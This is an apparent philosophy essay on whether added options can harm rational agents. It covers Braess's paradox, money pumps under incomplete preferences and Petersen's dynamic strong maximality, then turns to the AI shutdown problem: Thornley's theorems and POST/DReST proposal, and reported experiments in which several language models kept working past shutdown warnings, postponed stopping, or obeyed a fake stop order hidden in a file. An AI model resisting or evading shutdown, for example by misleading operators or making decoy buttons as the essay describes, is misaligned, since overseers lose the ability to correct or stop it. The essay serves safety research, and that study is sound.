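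Wedgwood does not think a theory of rational choice has to satisfy contraction consistency. In one of his examples there are three boxes, and his theory picks A from {A, B}, B from {B, C} and C from {A, C}. Whichever box it permits from all three, it rejects in one of the pairs. He replies that an agent can never be in two choice situations at once and needs only a ranking for the one it is in. The polite guest's choices showed that violating contraction consistency is not enough to make a choice irrational. But the case of X is still a strong objection, because the man has no norm or information that would explain why X matters.

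### A new road

An added option can also do harm when nobody makes predictions and everyone chooses well by their own standards. The standard example is Braess's paradox. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from the same suburb to the same city every morning. They can take a narrow road to junction A and then a wide road into the city, or a wide road to junction B and then a narrow road into the city. Each wide road always takes 45 minutes, and each narrow road takes one minute for every 100 cars on it.

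If half the drivers take each route, each narrow road carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes to drive. Every journey then takes 65 minutes, and no driver can save time by switching routes.

The government now builds a free road from A to B, so short that we can count its travel time as zero. Drivers can use it to take both narrow roads. A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 cars on it, while a wide road always takes 45. Each driver is therefore better off taking both narrow roads, whatever the others do. When they all do so, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and everyone's journey takes 80.

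The following table gives the journey times in minutes as more drivers use the new road and the rest split evenly between the old routes.

| Drivers using the new road | Journey by an old route | Journey by the new road | Average journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 40 (for the first to try it) | 65 |
| 500 | 67.5 | 45 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 50 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 75 | 60 | 67.5 |
| 4,000 | 85 (for anyone who switches back) | 80 | 80 |

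The first driver to find the new road saves 25 minutes. Each further driver also saves time by switching, but adds traffic to a narrow road that the others depend on. Once the others have all switched, a driver who refuses to use the new road takes 85 minutes on the old route instead of 65. The drivers could agree to ignore the new road, but anyone who broke the agreement would cut their journey from 65 minutes to 40. Even a traffic controller who could choose every car's route could use the new road to shorten the average journey by at most about 19 seconds, by sending 500 drivers along it.

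An evidential theorist might avoid the longer journey if she were certain that every other driver decides exactly as she does. She would then expect a journey of about 65 minutes if she tossed a coin between the two old routes, because everyone else would do the same. But ordinary commuters have little reason to think that their own choice is such strong evidence of what 3,999 strangers will do.

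### Burning a bridge

In the traffic case, each driver would like the others to lose an option. Sometimes an agent does better by giving up one of its own options. Suppose a small army holds an island, and an enemy is deciding whether to attack. The army can retreat only across a bridge.

| Outcome | Value to the army | Value to the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10 | 0 |
| Attack, and the army retreats | 4 | 6 |
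| Attack, and the army fights | 1 | −5 |

Without a bridge, the army would have to fight if attacked. The enemy would lose 5 by attacking, so it stays away and the army gets 10. With a bridge, the army would retreat from an attack, since retreating gives it 4 and fighting gives it 1. The enemy expects this and attacks, so the army gets 4. The option of retreating leaves the army 6 worse off, so it would do better to burn the bridge.

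Burning the bridge helps only if the enemy knows about it. If the army burns it secretly, the enemy attacks anyway, and the army has to fight and gets 1. Likewise, a secret bridge does no harm. The enemy stays away because it thinks the army cannot retreat, and the army still has an escape route if the enemy attacks after all.

The army could instead leave the bridge standing and announce that it will fight. But once an attack has begun, retreating is better for the army, so an enemy that understands this has no reason to believe the announcement. An army that reliably kept such promises would get 10 with the bridge still in place. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version of causal decision theory in which an agent similarly follows whatever plan it would have committed to earlier. Such an agent refuses to pay the 20 cents on Monday. But it still buys a box in the basic adversarial offer,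 because there is only one decision to plan for.

It is also unclear how much earlier the agent should imagine making the commitment. Suppose the agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the predictor examines the agent on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If it could have committed itself on Thursday, it would have chosen to take one box. So if the theory places the commitment at the agent's first decision, the agent should take one box. Without the choice about the peppermint, its first decision would come after the prediction, and it should take both boxes.

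### Are these really added options?

Adding an option should leave every old option available, but it is doubtful that this happened in several of these cases. The agent can still make the same movements, such as picking up the opaque box or driving through junction A, but they no longer have the same results. The next table compares the cases, using the causal theorist's results for Newcomb's problem and the adversarial offer. The last column is for the situation where nobody else knew about the addition in time to respond.

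| Case | Old action | Its result before the addition | Its result afterwards | What the agent gets afterwards | If nobody else knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 | $1,001,000 |
| New road | drive an old route | 65 minutes | 85 minutes | 80 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Bridge | stay and fight if attacked | 10 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Adversarial offer | buy nothing | $0 | $0 | −$0.25 | $2 |
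| Benchmark theory with X | don't press | 0 | 0 | −90 | −90 |

In the first three cases, the added option made the old action worse, and the agent then did better by taking the new one. Someone who believes that extra options cannot hurt a rational agent can therefore reply, as with the prenuptial agreement, that the agent was given a different set of options and chose the best one.

These descriptions do not need to mention the menu, so they differ from the trick of protecting a principle by describing every option in terms of its menu. The opaque box is empty, the narrow roads are full of cars, or the enemy has landed, and each of these facts could have come about in some other way. If 2,000 more commuters had moved to the suburb, the old routes would have become slower without any new road. The claim that extra options cannot hurt an agent whose old actions keep their results therefore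 still has content, and a counterexample could refute it.

In *Escaping the Cycle*, J. Dmitri Gallow presents a decision in which causal decision theory appears to violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so others can exploit its followers. He argues that the violation disappears once causal theorists better understand when a choice among a few options is part of a choice among more.

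The reply defends the agent's decision rule, but it is of little use to someone deciding whether to allow the added option, because the addition can still leave the agent worse off. A city council deciding whether to open a road has to take into account how drivers will respond. If the new road leads to congestion on an old route, the drivers stuck there are worse off, even if their route technically counts as a different option now.

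It does not cover the last two cases either, because buying nothing still costs nothing and leaving the button alone is still worth 0. The adversarial offer does depend on the seller's response, since a seller who expected no sale would have filled both boxes, and the buyer would have gained $2. Even after she has responded, though, he could keep what he had by declining, but causal decision theory does not permit that. In the case of X, nobody else responds, and the harm comes entirely from the rule.

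## Can a sequence of added options lead an agent to something worse than it had?

In a single decision, maximality never permits an action worse than one the agent already had. This guarantee can fail when options arrive one after another, even if nobody predicts the agent's choices.

### Two swaps

Suppose the traveller from the holiday example has booked a safari that comes with $50 of spending money. She prefers it to the same safari without the money, but she does not rank the plain scuba trip against either safari.

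The tour company offers to exchange her booking for the scuba trip. Her option set grows from {safari with $50} to {safari with $50, scuba}. She prefers neither to the other, so maximality permits both, and she swaps. The company then offers her the plain safari in exchange for the scuba trip. Her option set is now {scuba, plain safari}, and again she prefers neither. If she swaps a second time, she ends up with the safari she started with, without the $50.

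Neither choice violates Maximality. It would have forbidden the plain safari on a menu with all three holidays, but the two safaris never appear on the same menu. At each step, none of the holidays she may choose is worse than the one she has. But "not worse than" isn't transitive when a ranking has gaps, so two steps can leave her with a worse holiday than she started with, even if neither step does so on its own.

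Decision theorists call this sequence the *single-souring money pump*. If she decides on each offer by tossing a coin, she has a one in four chance of finishing with the plain safari. The company could make much more by charging $50 for every swap. As long as $50 never settles her choice between the two kinds of holiday, maximality permits her to pay each time. After ten swaps, she would have the safari again and be $500 poorer.

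The traveller could also have refused every offer. Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, distinguishes money pumps that an agent's preferences compel it to go through from those they only permit. Someone who strictly prefers fruit to ice cream, ice cream to cheese and cheese to fruit has to accept each trade around the circle, even for a small fee, whereas the traveller's preferences only permit her trades. Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if no sequence can compel it to take a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The traveller is unexploitable but not opportunistic.

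### Remembering what was turned down

One remedy is a rule never to choose anything worse than an option one turned down earlier. Once the traveller has given up the safari with $50, she may keep the scuba trip but may not take the plain safari. The rule also prevents the company from charging her for swap after swap. It can get $50 from her once, when she moves to the scuba trip, but the rule forbids the next swap because it would leave her with a worse version of the safari she gave up.

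One of this simple rule's two weaknesses is that it can leave her with no permissible option. Suppose she swaps to the scuba trip, the dive operator goes bankrupt, and the company offers her the plain safari or a voucher worth even less to her. Both are worse than the safari she turned down, so the rule forbids both. It needs a further clause for such cases.

The other weakness is that the rule covers only options she has already been offered. Suppose she starts with the plain safari and knows that she can exchange it for the scuba trip, and then exchange the scuba trip for the safari with $50. If she refuses the first exchange, she keeps the plain safari when she could have had the same trip and $50. The rule permits this because she had not yet been offered the safari with $50 when she refused.

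An even simpler rule is to keep what one has unless something strictly better is on offer. It blocks the losing sequence at the first swap and requires no memory of earlier menus. But it also blocks the first swap in the winning sequence, so it never lets her reach the better safari.

### Choosing a plan

Another remedy is to apply maximality once, to whole plans. If the traveller knows about both offers in advance, she has three plans: keep the safari with $50, swap once, or swap twice and end up with the plain safari. The third is worse than the first, so she may choose either of the other two. She then has to stick to her choice, because if she reconsiders after the first swap and looks only at what is still available, the plain safari becomes permissible again.

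This is *resolute choice*, which Edward McClennen proposed in 1990. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) quotes his description of it as a cooperative arrangement between a person's present and future selves. The usual objection is that a later self may have good reason to break the arrangement. For example, an army that planned to fight for its island would do better to retreat once the attack had begun. The traveller's later self has no such reason, because when she refuses the plain safari, she does not prefer it to the scuba trip. She can keep to the plan without going against the preferences she has at that moment. Resolute choice therefore seems much easier to defend for an agent with gaps in its preferences than for the army.

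However, a plan covers only the offers the agent expects. If the second offer is a surprise, the plan to "swap once" doesn't determine whether to accept it.

| Rule | May end with, starting from the safari with $50 | May end with, starting from the plain safari |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality at each choice | safari with $50, scuba, plain safari | plain safari, scuba, safari with $50 |
| Nothing worse than an option turned down | safari with $50, scuba | plain safari, scuba, safari with $50 |
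| Keep what you have unless something is better | safari with $50 | plain safari |
| Choose a plan and keep to it | safari with $50, scuba | scuba, safari with $50 |

In both sequences, only the last rule permits exactly the holidays that maximality would permit on a menu of all three.

### Strong maximality

Petersen's own remedy gives the same results as choosing a plan, but lets the agent reconsider as it goes. It builds on *strong maximality*, a rule for a single choice from Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. (He is not the Bradley who wrote the holiday example.) The rule works by elimination:

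1. Cross out every option to which the agent strictly prefers another available option.
2. Cross out any remaining option that the agent regards as exactly as good as one already crossed out.
3. Repeat the second step until it removes nothing more. Whatever is left is permissible.

The second step matters only when preferences are not transitive. In Bradley's example, a teacher knows her students' abilities only to within a range:

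| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats overlapping ranges as no difference. She ranks Ann above Bob, because Ann is clearly better at maths and their English ranges overlap. She ranks Bob and Carol as equals, because each is clearly better at one subject. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, and she leaves them unranked. If she has one prize to give, maximality permits her to give it to Ann or Carol. Strong maximality rules out Bob because he ranks below Ann, then rules out Carol because she is exactly as good as Bob, so it permits only Ann.

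Bradley's reason is that if two options are equally good, either both should be permissible or neither should. But oddly, under this rule Bob's entry eliminates Carol, although Bob cannot win and the teacher has learned nothing new about Carol. If only Ann and Carol had entered, either could have won.

Bradley proves that, with finitely many options, strong maximality always permits something exactly when preferences are *Suzumura consistent*, meaning that no cycle of options, each at least as good as the next, contains a strict preference. The teacher's ranking is Suzumura consistent even though it isn't transitive. For transitive preferences, strong maximality permits the same options as ordinary maximality. The traveller's preferences are transitive, so applying strong maximality to each of her choices separately would not save her $50.

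### Dynamic strong maximality

Petersen therefore adds a condition about the past. Under *dynamic strong maximality*, a plan is permissible at a given point if it meets two conditions:

- It is strongly maximal among the plans still available.
- No other plan that meets the first condition was previously more choiceworthy.

When the company offers the traveller the plain safari, both remaining plans meet the first condition, since she doesn't rank the scuba trip against the plain safari. The second condition rules out the plain safari because at the start, when all three holidays were available, the scuba trip was permissible and the plain safari was not.

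The second condition only breaks ties among plans that are acceptable now, so it never requires her to choose something she disprefers. It also always leaves her at least one permissible option. If the dive operator goes bankrupt, she may take the plain safari over the voucher, because she is no longer comparing plans that include the better safari.

Petersen proves that an agent following this rule is opportunistic under several ways of handling a series of choices. A *naive* agent picks a plan it finds acceptable now and picks again at every later point. If no chance is involved, such an agent can reach exactly the outcomes that were strongly maximal at the start. If chance is involved, the proof also requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

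A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later choices and works backwards from them. For this agent Petersen drops the requirement about probabilities, so the result extends to a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and several stages. Working backwards with ordinary strong maximality isn't enough, because an option can pass every comparison at a late stage and still be worse than something on a branch the agent has already left. The result follows almost immediately for a resolute agent, since it never carries out a plan that was worse than another at the start.

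The theorems assume that preferences are Suzumura consistent and that there are finitely many plans. The results involving chance also assume that preferences don't change and that the agent has a single probability function. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, Petersen's later paper *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom* characterises the most permissive rule of this general type for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences.

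These assumptions are fairly mild. The theorems counter the claim that incomplete preferences make agents pursue strictly dominated strategies, which Petersen attributes to John Wentworth and David Lorell. But, as with maximality in a single choice, the guarantee covers only losses as measured by the agent's own preferences.

### Trammelling

After the first swap, the traveller has to refuse the plain safari, even though she doesn't rank it against the scuba trip. An observer might well conclude that she prefers scuba. She may have to make more such refusals as she gets more offers. *Trammelling* is the worry that such rules make an agent behave more and more as if its preferences were complete. This matters to people who want the gaps in an agent's preferences to last, such as Elliott Thornley, whose proposal for AI systems that let people shut them down depends on such gaps. These gaps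 are not ties, and Wentworth and Lorell show in *Why Not Subagents?* that no utility function can represent preferences like the traveller's.

Petersen argues that, for an agent that knows which choices lie ahead, following a plan does not close any gaps in its preferences. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule may be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but both options were permissible at the start, and we have learned only which one it picked.

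A complete ranking also doesn't predict what the agent will do in other decisions. Suppose the traveller can choose the plain safari, the safari with $50 or the plain scuba trip. She will take one of the last two. We could explain this by saying she is indifferent between those two and prefers both to the plain safari. But the same ranking implies that if we replace the plain safari with a scuba trip that comes with $50, she will certainly take the new option. In fact, she might still choose the safari with $50.

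### Wentworth's objection

Wentworth replied in a comment that this only moves the trammelling to the first choice. As he understands the rule, the agent somehow selects one of its permissible plans at the start, then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit that plan. Not knowing in advance which plan the agent will select doesn't help, because preferences that gradually became complete in an unpredictable direction would still have become complete. He cares about what an AI system does, not what else would have been permissible. If a system settled on a plan in which nobody presses its shutdown button, and then worked to make sure nobody did, it would be no safer for having had another permissible plan.

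Petersen answers that trammelling means that repeated choice shrinks the set of permissible options, and choosing a plan does not shrink the set that was permissible at the start. This set matters because the agent does not mind how the probabilities are divided among the outcomes in it. If the safari with $50 and the scuba trip are both permissible, the traveller has no reason to pay for a better chance of one at the expense of the other. Petersen agrees that this isn't enough for a safe shutdown and that Thornley's proposal also needs its other requirements.

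Petersen and Wentworth are partly talking about different things. Petersen is right that the rule, dynamic strong maximality, does not require an agent to complete its preferences, but it doesn't prevent this either. A traveller who chose a safari whenever the rule permitted one would never violate it, and she would act exactly like someone who ranked every safari above every scuba trip. The rule doesn't specify how the agent picks among permissible plans, and Wentworth is worried about what happens after it has picked. He later proposed a test that doesn't depend on the word "permissible", which is whether a capable agent following the rule would still refuse to spend resources on switching between two unranked outcomes, in either direction. He thought that if it would, the rule would get around the main obstacle. Petersen's theorems do not settle this, because they do not describe an agent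 that also meets Thornley's other requirements.

Another commenter pointed to the winning sequence, in which the traveller starts with the plain safari and can reach the safari with $50 by way of the scuba trip. Every plan that avoids the first exchange leaves her with the plain safari, so dynamic strong maximality forbids it. She must therefore give up a safari for a scuba trip, although she has no preference between the two. Petersen replied that she may still end up with either the scuba trip or the better safari, so neither has become mandatory. That is true, but a later option has still made her first move mandatory. The rule therefore does not guarantee that an agent with preferential gaps will never go out of its way to trade one option for another when it has no preference between them.

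### Unexpected offers

The argument about the mule assumes that the agent knows what choices lie ahead. Suppose instead that the traveller gave up the safari with $50 without considering that she might later be offered the plain safari. When the offer comes, she faces a new decision and has no earlier plan to follow.

Petersen extends the rule by joining the new decision to the old one and judging the remaining plans as if the agent had known about all of them from the start. The agent must then refuse the plain safari. Petersen accepts that this is trammelling, because the agent never compared the plain safari with the alternatives when she made her first choice, and now she reliably rejects it for something she does not prefer to it. This cannot happen if the surprise adds only new routes to existing outcomes.

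Petersen also proves a limit on how far this can go. If all outcomes can be sorted into classes so that the agent ranks all outcomes within a class but none across classes, the best outcome in each class remains permissible however many surprises there are. This result assumes that preferences are transitive and does not cover chance events.

The limit allows quite a lot of trammelling. Suppose a traveller can choose a safari, a scuba trip or a skiing holiday, each with $0, $50 or $100 of spending money, and none of these amounts makes her prefer one kind of holiday to another. There are then 27 pairs of holidays of different kinds, all unranked. The theorem rules out trammelling only in the three pairs where both holidays come with $100. In each of the other 24, at least one holiday has a version with more money, and if the traveller has already turned that version down, she can no longer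 choose the version with less.

The assumption that outcomes sort into classes also fails for most ordinary gaps in preferences, because a large enough improvement to one option will make it better than the other. For example, the traveller would probably prefer a scuba trip plus $5,000 to a plain safari. She could then compare that trip with both the plain safari and the plain scuba trip, but she still could not compare the two plain holidays with each other, so these outcomes do not sort into classes. Petersen has another result without this assumption, but it covers only options that are unranked against each other, and only if the agent could never face anything better.

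Thornley accepts that an agent which avoids these losses will act as if it had completed its preferences, at least within any one sequence of choices. He denies that this is dangerous, because trammelling can turn a gap into something like a strict preference but cannot reverse a strict preference that the agent already has. The traveller may come to act as if she preferred scuba to the plain safari, but never as if she preferred the plain safari to the same trip with $50. So if an agent already strictly disprefers the actions we are worried about, trammelling will not lead it to choose them. This reply seems correct, but it is reassuring only if the agent really has those strict preferences.

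Thornley also doubts that an "as if" preference has all the usual features of a preference. The traveller refuses to exchange the scuba trip for the plain safari, but he thinks she may or may not be willing to pay even $1 to reduce the chance that a booking error will exchange them for her. Wentworth's test would check something close to this.

### Whether the past has to matter

Suppose two travellers each hold a scuba trip, and the company offers both of them the plain safari. One gave up a safari with $50 for her scuba trip, and the other won hers in a raffle. Although their preferences, option sets and futures are the same, dynamic strong maximality permits only the raffle winner to accept.

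In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, Peter Hammond (1988) rules out such differences by requiring an agent to choose as it would if the decisions still ahead were the whole problem, regardless of how it reached them. This requirement has some appeal in the travellers' case, because refusing the plain safari will not bring back the first traveller's $50.

Anyone who thinks the past should matter can include it in the outcomes, as Hammond's approach requires for anything that ought to affect a decision, including regret and sunk costs. This is the same move as redescribing the slices of cake, but the first traveller probably does not care about her booking history in the way that the polite guest cares about manners.

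A rule that depends only on the outcomes available now, and permits both options whenever the agent doesn't rank them, will permit the two swaps. A rule that ignores the past must be stricter to avoid the loss. The first traveller could refuse the scuba trip because she foresees that she might later exchange it for the plain safari, but this doesn't help if the second offer is a surprise. She could keep whatever she has unless she is offered something better, but then she misses the winning sequence. Or she could always favour one kind of holiday, which amounts to filling the gap in her preferences.

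This doesn't show that her second swap would be irrational. On Hedden's view, only individual decisions can be rational or irrational, and each of hers was fine. But she can want her $50 without believing that she would be irrational. If she wants to remain free to choose either holiday at every stage and to be sure of never losing money this way, she has to remember either the safari she turned down or the plan she made. If she forgets both, she is in the raffle winner's position, and her preferences won't stop her from accepting the swap.

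## Can an agent be built that will not use an added option to prevent its shutdown?

An agent that always takes the best option on a fixed ranking never does worse by that ranking when it gains a new option. But if the people in charge of the agent would rank its options differently, the new option can lead it to do worse by their ranking. Thornley's work on AI systems concerns such a case, in which an agent gains a way to stop people from switching it off.

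Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, describes an agent with a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. Suppose continuing to run is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down is worth 4, and the chance that someone presses the button is 0.5. Leaving the button alone then has an expected value of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. If the agent gains an action that cuts the chance to 0.1, that action has an expected value of 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4, so an agent that maximises expected value will take it. The last column of the table shows the results if shutting down is worth 12 instead.

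| Action | Chance of a press | Value if shutdown is worth 4 | Value if shutdown is worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | 9.4 | 10.2 |
| Leave alone | 0.5 | 7 | 11 |
| Cause | 0.9 | 4.6 | 11.8 |

Leaving the button alone is never the only best action. It ties with the other two actions if shutting down is worth exactly 10, and otherwise one of them is better.

### Thornley's theorems

Thornley proves a similar result for agents that need not maximise expected value. It rests on six assumptions:

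- *Option set independence*: the agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- *Transitivity*: the agent's preferences are transitive, as in an ordering.
- *Backward induction*: the agent predicts what it would do after each action and judges the action accordingly.
- *Better chances*: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.
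- *Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries*: moving probability between results that the agent regards as equally good makes no difference to it.
- *Indifference to attempted button manipulation*: the agent does not care in itself whether it has interfered with the button.

Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers running on to shutting down will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. The proof follows the table. Since interfering is neither good nor bad in itself, the three actions differ only in their probabilities, and the agent takes the one most likely to lead to the outcome it prefers.

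This result would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but a second theorem suggests that such indifference is rare if the agent's preferences are complete. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can find zero to five in either a short run or a long one. It prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six of these pairs, so it has some reason to interfere with the button in at least 30.

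Interfering with shutdown usually takes time and energy, which a third theorem takes into account. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts at the next step than 50 now, and does not care whether it shuts down immediately or after one more step in which it finds nothing. It then prefers finding nothing now and 101 facts at the next step to finding 50 now and shutting down, so it would give up 50 discoveries to keep running. A less patient agent would give up less to avoid shutdown, but it would also be less useful.

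The last of the six assumptions looks easiest to reject, since designers could train the agent to dislike interfering. Thornley doubts that they could rely on this. An agent might learn not to block the button but still mislead its operators, make a decoy button or recruit another agent to help. The dislike could also be too weak to outweigh an unusually large gain.

### If preferences can depend on the option set

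Without option set independence, an agent may prefer to keep running when it has one set of options and to shut down when it has another, so we can no longer use the theorem to predict what it will do. This does not make the agent safe, because its preferences might vary in a way that leads it to interfere with its shutdown only when interfering is easy.

Thornley mentions Stuart Armstrong's proposal to add a correction to the agent's values so that it is always indifferent to the shutdown button. In a simplified version, the agent receives a bonus that makes shutting down worth as much as continuing to run. In the table's first case, a bonus of 6 makes all three actions worth 10.

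Suppose that continuing to run means doing a job worth 10, and the agent then gains the option of a job worth 15. The bonus rises to 11, making shutdown worth 15. The agent was indifferent between shutting down and doing the first job, but now it prefers shutting down to doing that job. The added option has changed how the two original options compare, which violates option set independence.

Such dependence need not be irrational, as the polite guest's choices suggested, and designers might want it even if it were. But indifference permits all three actions. If interfering has a downside, the agent will leave the button alone, but it also has no reason to repair a broken button. Thornley thinks the approach has some promise but notes that Soares and colleagues found several ways these agents fail to be shutdownable.

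### Asking the agent to stop

Preferences can also depend on what people say. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts option set independence for the sake of argument but objects that nobody in Thornley's model asks the agent to shut down. For example, his dog would rather eat what it has found on a walk than drop it, but prefers to drop it once he tells it to.

A request can change an agent's beliefs. Suppose continuing to run is worth 10 if all goes well and −90 if it leads to a disaster. The agent at first sees no risk of disaster, but an urgent request to stop raises its estimate to 10%. Continuing to run is now worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−90) = 0, while shutting down is still worth 4. The value of preventing the press falls from 9.4 to 0.4, and leaving the button alone is worth 2. The theorem still applies, but it now implies that the agent will try to cause its own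 shutdown.

An agent may also care about people's wishes for their own sake. It will then not be indifferent between obeying an order and defying it, even if everything else turns out the same. Such an agent violates the sixth assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Both replies require the agent to care about people. A disaster for humanity does not make continuing to run less valuable to an agent that cares only about making paperclips. Thorstad answers that an agent that sometimes fails to do what people want is very different from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He thinks anyone who uses the theorem to argue that AI threatens human survival has to defend the claim that agents will be that indifferent to people. He seems right about what the theorem proves, but a designer who wants a safeguard against badly trained agents cannot assume that training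 gave them the right concerns.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give the agent preferences that depend on what people ask. If people say "shut down", the agent prefers shutting down, and if they say "don't", it prefers to stay on. A fixed bonus for obeying would not be enough, because the gain from preventing the press could exceed it. In the first example that gain is 2.4 points, which a bonus of 5 outweighs, but it would be 38.4 if running on were worth 100. They therefore give obedience *lexical priority*, so the agent compares its options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. They show that this solves the problem in theory, but acknowledge that such preferences would be hard for an agent to learn from examples. Lexical priority also cannot help if the agent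 fails to recognise that misleading its operator is a way of evading shutdown.

### What current models do

Experiments with language models have found both compliance with shutdown and resistance to it. The most widely discussed is *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. As Thorstad recounts, they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and each model had to run a small program to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request would trigger a script to shut it down. The experimenters counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

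The models had instructions to finish the problems and no instruction to allow the shutdown, so they may have treated the script as an obstacle. When Schlatter and colleagues told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when they added that it should allow the shutdown even if this interrupted the task, and to 2% when they told it that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

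Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, followed this up in *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity?* (2025). According to Thorstad, they removed the remaining resistance in three leading models by explaining that the models could comply by continuing to request the next problem. Resistance also disappeared when they explained that the shutdown was meant to replace the model with a more capable one. That reason would be unlikely to reassure an agent trying to preserve itself, so the result favours confusion over self-preservation as an explanation.

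One finding fits this explanation less well. Benavoli and colleagues report that most models in Schlatter's experiment resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, where developers put instructions that are meant to take precedence over a user's. An instruction with more authority should have left the models less doubt about what to do.

The newer *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) inserted requests to stop into records of partly finished computing tasks. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or check who was asking by verifying the operator's digital signature. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, the non-compliance rate was 0.8% on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded conversations with developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7% on the command-line tasks.

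In a smaller set of runs without the signature check, Qwen's rate on those tasks was 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 was 23.0% instead of zero. Some of this caution is useful. When the experimenters hid a fake order to stop in a file the agent was reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 times, Fable 5 obeyed once, and Qwen never did.

Models sometimes failed to comply even when requests were clear and verifiable, so doubt about the source does not explain every failure. In the developer conversations, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one of the software repairs, the model Kimi K3 verified a request and then postponed stopping, saying it had not yet submitted its finished work. That may not be its real reason, but it at least looks like putting the task first. In most non-compliant responses in the two sets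 of benchmark tasks, the model kept working, which is milder than disabling a button.

### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley's own proposal is a further safeguard, meant to work even if the agent misunderstands requests or doesn't care about them. It drops the assumption that the agent's preferences are complete. In Thornley (2025), *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, a *trajectory* is roughly the whole life of an agent, and its length is the number of steps before the agent shuts down. Under *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST, the agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths.

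Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. The holiday traveller lacks a preference between a safari and a scuba trip, but would choose the scuba trip if enough money were added to it. A POST-agent's lack of preference between a long trajectory and a short one must remain no matter how much the long one is improved.

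Thornley argues that the agent need not choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because in practice it is never certain how long it will run. Resisting may raise the chance of a long run from 1% to 99%, but both lengths are possible either way. The agent is therefore choosing between two gambles over the same lengths, and POST does not require a random choice between such gambles.

He argues that a competent agent will instead be *neutral*, meaning that it never gives something up to shift probability from one length to another. Similarly, someone who doesn't mind which flavour of ice cream she gets will not bribe the seller to rig the prize wheel. The next table applies this idea to an agent that wants only paperclips.

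| Action | Paperclips if it shuts down early | Paperclips if it shuts down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent instead compares the actions separately at each length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at both lengths, so it reliably allows shutdown, even though it has goals nobody wanted. Thornley uses maximality to extend the result to larger menus. Because the agent prefers allowing shutdown to resisting it, resisting is impermissible whenever allowing is available, whatever other options are added.

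The argument applies only if resisting shutdown makes the agent at least slightly worse off. In the first example it didn't, because the agent received 4 if it shut down and 10 if it ran on, whichever action it took. Neutrality doesn't rule out any of the three actions there, so the agent may choose among them at random. Thornley expects such cases to be very rare, since resisting nearly always uses resources that the agent could have spent on its goals. Training the agent to dislike resisting would also help, since even a weak and inconsistent dislike would give it some reason not to resist in these cases.

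An agent might also block its shutdown by accident, for example by building a paperclip factory on top of the button. Thornley proposes having several ways to shut it down.

The case is harder if the agent would take successful resistance as evidence of its own power. Suppose it therefore expects 10 paperclips, rather than 2, if it resists and shuts down late. Resisting is now worse for an early shutdown and better for a late one, so neutrality does not determine whether the agent resists. Thornley answers that surviving after very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would then prefer a feeble attempt, which in his example raises its chance of avoiding early shutdown by only 0.01 percentage points. This answer depends on the agent drawing that inference, and it would be less reassuring if a low-effort attempt were likely to succeed.

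### Training agents to choose at random

Ordinary training tends to produce agents that always take the same action in the same situation. Thornley's method uses a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), which shrinks each time the agent repeats a trajectory length. The agent cannot observe or remember which lengths it chose before, so it can't alternate between them.

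In a simplified version, an agent plays four games, each of which can be short or long. A perfectly played game earns 1, multiplied by 0.9 for every earlier game of the same length. An agent that always picks the long game earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.44. An agent that picks each game's length by coin toss earns about 3.71 on average.

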